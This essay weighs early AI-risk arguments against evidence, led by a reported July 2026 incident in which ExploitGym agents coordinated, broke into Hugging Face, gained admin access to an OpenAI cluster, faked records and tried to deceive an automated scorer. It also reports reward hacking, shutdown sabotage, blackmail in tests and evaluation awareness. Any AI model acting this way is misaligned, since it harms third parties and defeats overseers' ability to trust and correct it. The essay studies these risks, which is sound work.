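In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally ran the largest test of these claims. It had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

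These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained private data, though Scientific American reported that Hugging Face had found no evidence of changes to its public models. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons nobody has explained, and Hugging Face locked out the others the next day. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI discovered the attack only after an alarm on 19 July, when other agents had gained administrator access to one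 of its own computing clusters.

Investigators found that the agents turned to Hugging Face to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Early accounts, such as Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, had supposed that they were looking for the answer key. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible as set, and agents given impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. They thought Hugging Face was a likely place to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

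The investigators took 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had an AI label the reasons each one gave in its written reasoning. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
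| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When the AI had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. The early accounts may therefore have been right about a minority of the agents.

The investigators didn't check these labels closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the reading, and they found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

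Some readers objected to how people described the incident. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, agreed with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that phrases such as "giddy with excitement" make the agents sound too human, and would have preferred something like an air-crash report. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found the same habit in their review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, some of which linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious. The objection is reasonable, but the early claims can be tested without settling whether an agent wants anything, because they concern what systems do, which the transcripts record.

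### The letter and the purpose

Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a superintelligence finds a way of "satisfying the criteria of its final goal that violates the intentions of the programmers". Yudkowsky's machine that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces is an example. Both thought a system could do well on whatever measure its makers gave it while defeating its purpose.

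There was good evidence for this before July 2026. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30 per cent, at a set of machine-learning research tasks. When a task rewarded fast programs, for example, it sometimes tampered with the timer. On another set of tasks, where it could not see how the scoring worked, it cheated in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this sort of behaviour, and it answered no every time.

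The Hugging Face agents also wrote that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". The investigators searched a sample of transcripts and found no agent that had decided the attack was part of its task.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, disagreed that the AI had gone wrong. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* quotes his remark that the model "was doing what it was asked", and he blamed the instructions. If he were right, the incident would match Bostrom's central example, a machine that follows bad instructions to a bad result, even more closely. But the instructions clearly required agents to use only the specified flaw. The agents violated both the wording and the purpose of their instructions to pursue a pass mark. This differs from the early writers' main worry, which was badly worded goals, because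 the wording here was adequate. Training that rewards high scores is an obvious possible cause, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose.

The early claim was right, and it has more evidence supporting it than any of the others. Companies' fixes have not kept up with the cheating so far. In 2025 single models were altering timers, and a year later hundreds of agents were cooperating for days to defeat a scorer. A more hopeful view, which ndurner reports and finds plausible in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, is that companies will fix each kind of cheating as it appears, much as they reduced simple cheating on coding tests.

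### Resources and the off switch

Omohundro began *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot. Without special precautions, he wrote, the robot "will resist being turned off, will try to break into other machines" and will acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. This claim is now called instrumental convergence. The evidence about acquiring resources is much stronger than the evidence about resisting shutdown.

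The agents in July did seek resources. They took over someone else's computing capacity, gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure, and collected passwords they had no immediate use for. Two-thirds of the joiners in the table gave access to infrastructure or credentials as a reason. Nobody had told them to acquire these things, and their goal of passing a cybersecurity test was about as far from world domination as the goal of Omohundro's chess robot. The hacking task probably explains the methods they chose, and agents asked to write poetry would probably have left passwords alone. But the task doesn't explain why they looked for capabilities of general use to all of them.

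The agents showed little interest in their own survival. Much of their research depended on agents that agreed to run experiments likely to end their own runs so that others could learn from the results. "Sacrifice rational," one wrote, after noting that its own chance of success was probably close to zero. Others were more careful. One prepared a risky experiment on the scorer but abandoned it shortly before submitting its answer, because it put the chance of ruining its own task above 20 per cent and the chance that the experiment would help below 5 per cent.

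Omohundro's reasoning can account for both decisions. Self-protection is only a means to a goal, so an agent that can't reach its goal has no reason to protect itself. But his argument gives an agent with a hopeless task no reason to help other agents with their tasks. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, listed this altruism among five things she had got wrong before the investigation began. Most of the agents were copies of one model, and an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that its training had included some cooperation with other agents. Either fact might explain the altruism, and neither is in the early texts. Bostrom and Omohundro usually wrote about one system with one goal.

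The evidence on whether models resist shutdown comes mostly from experiments. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. In tests from May 2025, o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. A later paper covered more models and reported sabotage rates of up to 97 per cent under some sets of instructions. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a more mundane explanation: the models may simply have given the instruction to finish the problems priority over the instruction to allow the shutdown. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made it clear that the shutdown came first, the models they tested complied.

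That result is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation, and the July incident doesn't show one either. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, the ones the investigators quote mostly waited or told the others that their passwords no longer worked. ndurner concluded that the models "stayed corrigible this time", meaning they still accepted correction. Omohundro was right about resources, but his argument about shutdown has weak support at best, from models that sometimes treat an off switch as just another obstacle to finishing the task.

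### Behaviour under test

Bostrom wrote of the treacherous turn that "while weak, an AI behaves cooperatively." He claimed that the system can recognise a test, that it behaves better when it recognises one, and that it is waiting until it is strong enough to act on its real goals.

Models now pass the first part fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) had models sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would correctly pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

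The second part also has support. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic had models manage the email of a fictional company. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs. When Anthropic asked it to consider first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was a test. This doesn't establish that believing it was a test caused the restraint, because Anthropic didn't control which belief the model reached. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) provided stronger evidence of causation in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They altered the models' written reasoning. Models acted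 covertly less often when the reasoning mentioned a test, and more often when it did not.

Critics reply that such behaviour is an artefact of the tests. Every detail in the blackmail experiment points to blackmail, they argue, and a model trained on human stories may just be continuing the story. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, made a more general case in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked proper controls, and saw human intentions in what the animals did. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the 96 per cent figure as a measure of how often a model would blackmail anyone in real life.

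That objection is weaker against the July incident, because nobody had written the scenario to provoke an attack and the company attacked was real. Critics explain the incident in other ways. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, thinks that OpenAI connected an unpredictable system to powerful tools without enough care, and dismisses talk of malicious intent as nonsensical. Haldar thinks the incident was more a failure of systems than of alignment. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* points out that nearly all of the agents came from one internal model. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. These points are all true, and they affect how far the results generalize. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were no more than 6 per cent of them. The investigators found that over 90 per cent of the agents already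 established on the board soon joined the attack, but those agents had all begun to break the rules before it started. Still, careless engineering and dangerous tendencies can both explain the incident, since Omohundro's warning was about what would happen without precautions.

The third part of Bostrom's claim fared worst in July. The agents knew they were in a test and misbehaved anyway, which is the reverse of a treacherous turn. They did put great effort into hiding their cheating. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, although all the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials. But they were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and hardly ever wrote about deceiving people. Cotra finds this only mildly reassuring, because the same methods would work on records that people read. Judging by the agents' motives and cooperation,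 she thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of early 2026 to a full AI takeover, though this is a personal judgement and nobody has a scale for measuring it.

Models behave differently when they notice they are being tested, as Bostrom expected. There is no good evidence yet of a system that hides its aims from people over a long period while it waits to become stronger, but there would also be none if a system were doing this successfully.

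### One small project, in days or weeks

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local jump in AI ability, taking "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He thought a single project might make the jump without enormous amounts of computing.

Nothing like that has happened. Several companies have stayed close in capability, and progress has required far more money than any small project could raise. Hanson, who expected many competitors, has been more accurate on this point.

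Mohamed El Louadi, a management scholar at the University of Tunis, goes further in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), arguing that no system has ever shown sustained self-improvement and that progress has followed a smooth curve with no sign of a sudden leap. His first point was sound when he made it, in November 2025, but his graphs add little evidence for the second. He did not measure the smooth curve directly. He calculated it from the growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes smooth progress, so it could not have shown a leap. His other graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, a general knowledge test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no model can score above 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached the top.

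The speed of the leap Yudkowsky predicted remains untested, since his defenders can fairly say that it was supposed to follow a threshold nobody has reached. That defense doesn't extend to the idea that a small project would make the leap. Many researchers have stopped relying on either idea. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes a new group of scenarios in which people lose control gradually, as AI takes over one kind of work after another, and contrasts them with the sudden takeovers in Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Cotra's fear has changed in a similar way. She can imagine agents secretly running inside a large AI company, compromising its security and influencing each new model, while the company hands over more work to them. That could happen quickly, but it would start at one of the richest companies in the world rather than in a small project.

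### Code that rewrites itself

The idea of a sudden leap came partly from imagining an AI that could redesign itself. In a 2006 draft, Yudkowsky described one that could "rewrite its code from scratch", including the part that did the rewriting. The Singularity Institute therefore worked on how such a program could keep its goals through each revision.

Today's AI works differently. Training sets a model's billions of parameters, and nobody can read the model's goals or rules from them. A model can't revise itself by editing a few lines of code, because its goals and rules aren't written in code. Because of this error, the institute spent years working on a kind of machine that nobody built, much as Littman had warned with his airbag analogy.

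In the early writers' defence, Yudkowsky had also feared that researchers would combine methods they didn't understand, which is closer to what happened, and AI does contribute to its own development in a looser sense. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve computer programs. It sped up one calculation in the training of Gemini, the model family that AlphaEvolve itself used, and shortened the training by 1 per cent. If ten successive versions each saved another 1 per cent, the last would still need about 90 per cent of the original time. Savings of that size don't cause an intelligence explosion, though judging by Anthropic's figure for the share of its code that Claude writes, AI's contribution seems to have grown a great deal since. The original picture was still wrong, because the systems that now help to build their successors work much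 as human programmers do, writing code and running experiments at a company that pays for the computers.

### Telling a machine what people value

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky wrote, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He argued that human values have so many parts that any short description will leave out something important, and that a powerful machine will sacrifice whatever the description omits.

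Language models appear to have made it much easier to specify human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) pointed out that GPT-4 could already judge everyday moral questions about as well as most people, although nobody had written human values into it as rules. He argued that Yudkowsky's institute had thought it would be very hard to produce any usable description of what people value, and that GPT-4 more or less was one. He thought the institute's researchers should admit that part of the problem had turned out easier than they had said, and become more hopeful. He didn't claim that GPT-4's moral judgment made AI safe, or that the institute had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

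Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. He said the institute had always been talking about getting human values into an AI's goals, which is different from getting them into its picture of the world. The older texts partly support him. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a machine with the wrong goal "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". A year earlier, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the institute, had published the essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. But Yudkowsky's smiling-face example depended on a machine that had learned the wrong idea of happiness. Current chatbots can explain why a molecular picture of a smile isn't a happy person, so Barnett was right that part of the problem had become easier.

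In the July transcripts, the agents often recognised that the attack was wrong, but this did little to stop it. One called it malicious and refused to take part. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents first. One of them vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, while the break-in continued. More typically, an agent noted that the attack was out of bounds and then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that had done so.

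The incident also bears on Barnett's suggestion that people could use a model's moral judgement to specify what they want. Developers might have one model judge whether another's behaviour is acceptable, and reward the second model accordingly. The agents in July believed that a model of this kind was judging them, and spent days looking for ways to deceive it. A model that judges ordinary behaviour well may still be inadequate when capable systems have a strong reason to fool it.

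The early claim was wrong if it meant that human values would be hard for machines to learn, but if it meant that machines would not reliably act on those values, it has held up, though less strongly than the early texts suggested. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems that do roughly what they are asked, and almost nothing in Yudkowsky's essay or Bostrom's book would have led a reader to expect that from systems with such imperfect training.

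### How much credit the early writers deserve

In August 2026, Muehlhauser had the AI system Claude read four early texts and judge how accurate they were. He summarised Claude's assessments of Yudkowsky's 2006 draft and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* by saying that both got the shape of the problem mostly right and the shape of the technology mostly wrong. Some of the drives described in Omohundro's paper had appeared, according to his summary, but in systems unlike the ones Omohundro expected. The fourth text was a 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Claude's main conclusion was that Yudkowsky had been both the most wrong and the most prescient participant.

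These summaries agree with much of the evidence above but add little to it. Muehlhauser told Claude to check its own work and said he had not vetted the assessments. He also chose the texts, and as a former head of the institute, he was unlikely to pick its most embarrassing ones.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, deliberately listed Yudkowsky's mistakes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), because he thought people were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's extreme pessimism. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity. The list also included the Singularity Institute's 2001 forecast about its own AI, and Yudkowsky's 2008 view, of which he was very confident, that AI would advance in a sudden, local leap. Garfinkel acknowledged that the list was one-sided and that Yudkowsky deserved credit for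 taking the danger seriously so early.

Yudkowsky has long disowned what he wrote before 2002, and forecasts he made at about twenty are poor evidence about his judgement now. His prediction of a leap is harder to excuse, since he was 29 and defended it at length against a capable opponent. It also matters most to his pessimism. If an AI can go from harmless to unstoppable in a week, its makers have to get its goals right at the first attempt, whereas if progress takes years, they can find and correct some of their mistakes. OpenAI had that chance in July and took about a week to notice the problem.

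## Why did some AI researchers change their minds, and others not?

Many of the scientists who now warn about AI changed their minds before most of this evidence existed. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio both said they had underestimated the danger. LeCun disagreed and still does. All three understood the technology and had seen the same systems, so ignorance can't explain their disagreement.

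### How the subject became respectable

Stuart Russell raised the danger of losing control of AI on a conference panel in 2013, a year before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In April 2014 he wrote an article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. They argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". Hawking's fame attracted readers, but Russell was the respected computer scientist among them. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all played down the danger at the time.

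In January 2015 all three nevertheless signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit Tegmark had co-founded. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. LeCun's signature is good evidence that signing it committed people to little.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and two colleagues, gave researchers specific problems to work on. Its main example was a cleaning robot. If its makers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras, and if they reward it only for speed, it might knock over a vase. Amodei and his colleagues acknowledged that some people feared far worse, but argued that engineers could study accidents without settling whether those fears were justified. A student could now run experiments on AI safety and publish the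 results at an ordinary conference.

The drawback was that existential risk, the largest danger, almost disappeared from the technical writing. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) reported that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested four reasons: protecting all of humanity is too large a goal for one researcher; computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their inventions might do; researchers could explain the same work through smaller, more concrete safety problems; and press coverage that leaned on science fiction put some academics off.

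Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as discussing the risk at length, since their own reading list includes *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a 2014 agenda from Yudkowsky's institute. Still, someone who learned the subject from conference papers could easily have missed that some of its founders worried about extinction. All four reasons would have kept researchers quiet whether or not the danger was real, which supports Karnofsky's later view of the experts' silence.

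### What Hinton and Bengio said had changed

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that he left mainly so he could criticise the company. Hinton rejected that account when newspapers first gave it, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly.

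He told the *New York Times* that he had expected AI to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or even later, and that he no longer thought so. For decades he had tried to make neural networks more like the brain, assuming this would improve them. By 2023 he suspected that neural networks already had a better way of learning than the brain. A large language model had perhaps a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a brain, yet it stored far more facts than any person knows. A thousand copies of a model can also each be trained on different material and then combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy gains from all of it, whereas people have to explain things to one another in words.

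The point about copying is strong, because it follows from how digital computers work. The comparison of connections is weaker. A model needs vastly more text than a child does to learn to speak, so by that measure the brain is still the better learner. Hinton has remained worried. He recently told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

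Bengio published several accounts of his change of mind in 2023. He had known the arguments for years and had read Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine-learning researcher who knew him remembers that he had moved quite early from calling the concern nonsense to thinking that a few people should work on it, but that more urgent problems came first. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded him that machines could pass for human in conversation. He had thought that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and he now put it at between 5 and 20 years. He also gave a psychological reason for his slowness: scientists want to believe their work is good for the world, so they avoid arguments that it might not be.

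Both men changed their estimate of how soon the old arguments would matter, and neither credited a new argument. The old arguments were still necessary, because someone who had never heard them could have taken GPT-4 as simply good news. But they had been available since at least 2014 without alarming either man, so new capabilities seem to have changed their minds. People's explanations of their own changes of mind are not fully reliable, though the dates are consistent with these.

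### Speaking in company

Colleagues' behaviour affected what researchers were willing to say in public. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

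Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic. LeCun did not. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the hundreds of other signatories included academics, politicians and philanthropists who had no AI company to promote. The sentence gives no date, probability, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all four could sign it. They had still put their names to a statement about "extinction", a word that was not in the 2015 letter.

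In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The same month, Palisade Research released filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, which he called absurdly high.

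These interviews are weak evidence of how many people had changed their minds. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts, and says that members of safety teams are overrepresented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The warnings are also not independent of one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community in which Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, is married to Cotra.

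### What ordinary researchers think

Surveys are a better guide to the wider field. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. On average, respondents put the chance that advanced AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. Some were attendees of conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI, who were not typical of the field.

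AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four surveys that cover "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date in the table is the year by which the researchers, taken together, gave such machines a 50 per cent chance of existing.

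| Survey | Invited | Answers analysed | Response rate | 50% date | Median chance of an extinction-level outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 22% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The figures in the last column answer two different questions. In 2016 the researchers estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. The later figures come from a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

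The 50 per cent date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It then came 12 years closer between a survey done just before ChatGPT's release and one done a year later. That fits what Hinton and Bengio said about new capabilities. But the median researcher's estimate of the chance of disaster was 5 per cent in both surveys, and rose to 10 per cent only in the survey of December 2024.

Even the doubling of the median exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a small share of them switch between those answers. The mean answer to the same question rose only from 16.2 per cent in 2023 (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3 per cent in 2024. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance was 38 to 51 per cent in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51 per cent across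 all the wordings in 2024.

Most researchers therefore came to expect very capable AI sooner without becoming much more pessimistic. That makes sense if they never accepted the argument that such AI would be hard to control, because they would have no reason to fear a machine they considered safe arriving sooner. Hinton and Bengio seem to have already accepted enough of the argument for an earlier date to worry them.

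Support for research on reducing AI's risks rose earlier. In 2016, according to Critch and Krueger, 48 per cent of respondents wanted society to give it more priority. By the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, this had risen to about 69 per cent. It was 72 per cent in the latest survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Most of the rise came before the most famous new capabilities, so new capabilities can't fully explain it. Papers such as *Concrete Problems* and the growing number of colleagues working on safety are plausible causes, although the surveys do not test them.

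### How far to trust the surveys

The dates depend heavily on the question. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the 50 per cent date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported an even larger gap for the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every job. The two dates can't both be right, and Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey do not know why they are so far apart. Changes over time in the answer to the same question are more informative than any single year.

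Definitions of disaster vary just as much. NDTV cites a panel of more than 270 experts who estimated a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless people introduce more safeguards. The panel defined catastrophic harm as either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, and one severe hurricane can cause losses that large.

The low response rates are another weakness. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that about 95 per cent of those who began the survey finished it, and that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5 per cent median. This is good evidence that enthusiasts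 for AI safety did not produce the result. We can infer less from it about researchers who had considered the danger, dismissed it, and ignored the invitation.

Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace thought that perhaps a tenth of the people who did not reply might have stayed away because of their opinions, though she considered even that unlikely. In 2023 about 85 per cent of those invited did not reply, so a tenth of them would be 8.5 per cent of everyone invited. Suppose they would all have answered zero and everyone else resembled the respondents. On this rough calculation, the true median would lie at (50 − 8.5) ÷ 91.5, or about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which was still 5 per cent according to AI Impacts. The result would change only if many more people had declined for this reason.

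*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that selection could instead make the dates too early, because such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Portfolio adds that employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The December 2024 answers are also old and don't show how researchers reacted to the attack on Hugging Face.

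Some critics reject the percentages altogether. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a number such as 10 per cent sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that has no data behind it. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave a chance of 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. He concludes that "the field can't agree on anything".

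Both criticisms are fair if someone treats the median as a measurement of the danger, but it still measures opinion. As AI Impacts argues, it refutes the once common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. A separate study of more than 4,000 researchers suggests that extinction isn't their main worry, since only 3 per cent named existential risk as their primary concern. Researchers also disagree about the pace of development. When asked in 2024 which pace would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

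### The case for remaining unconvinced

LeCun's two main objections concern whether language models lead to human-level AI and whether such an AI would be dangerous. On the first, he argues that text contains too little information about the world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain around 20 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model in 2023. He concludes that machines will need to learn from video and physical experience, and to build an internal model of the world for planning.

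Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, however, and people who are blind from birth grow up no less intelligent, so the number of bytes can't be what matters most. LeCun also argued that a model that writes one word at a time will drift into error. If each word has a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, a 500-word answer has a less than 1 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of avoiding one. But newer models can recover from many errors, because they check and correct their own reasoning over many thousands of words, which is how they won olympiad gold medals. His broader claim that they lack some essential ability is harder to test. He has left Meta to start a company that builds the alternative he recommends, so he now has money as well as reputation at stake.

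LeCun holds that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He argues that evolution gave that desire to people and other social animals, and that engineers need not build it into machines. He expects engineers to make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. In a public exchange in 2019, Russell replied that a robot told to fetch coffee would not need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The transcripts from July 2026 partly support each of them. The agents sought resources, as Russell's side would expect, but did little to preserve themselves.

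Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a superintelligence would pursue a goal without regard for human values, or without caring that "killing all humans is not right", as she said in an interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues. Many of the July agents wrote that the attack was wrong and carried on, which is some evidence against relying on this. They were far from superintelligent, but greater intelligence would not obviously have made them care more.

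Gary Marcus, a different kind of sceptic, has argued for years that neural networks will remain unreliable however much data they are trained on, and that AGI will require combining them with systems that follow explicit rules. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", which looks badly timed given how much it has achieved since. He nonetheless signed the 2023 letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. He wants strict regulation because unreliable systems are already in wide use, and this argument doesn't depend on his being right about the technology's limits.

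The most developed alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factories took some forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to rebuild the factories around them. Similarly, developers have to turn a new AI method into a product, and organisations then have to learn to use it, which takes longest where mistakes are dangerous.

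Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual story of misalignment leaves out a step. A system would need control of important things before it could turn the world into paperclips, and they argue that people will not give it that control until it has proved reliable in less important work. They do not claim to have ruled out catastrophe. Since nobody can estimate its probability, they would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict the technology to a few trusted companies, a policy that could concentrate power.

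The July attack counts against this view, because OpenAI gave powerful tools to agents that had not proved reliable. A good record in minor tasks is also less reassuring if models can tell when someone is testing them. But Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was limited, that an ordinary security response ended the break-in, and that companies will be more careful as a result. The attack does not affect their separate claim about slow adoption.

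Many researchers share the technical doubts. In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 52 per cent said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19 per cent said current methods were enough, and 26 per cent said they might be, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The two surveys' samples and questions differ too much for the results to show a trend.

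These answers don't settle when AGI will arrive, though they are often quoted against people who expect it soon. A researcher can believe that scaling will fail and still expect someone to find the missing idea within five years, particularly if AI helps look for it. In the October poll, 22 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years.

### When AI does the research

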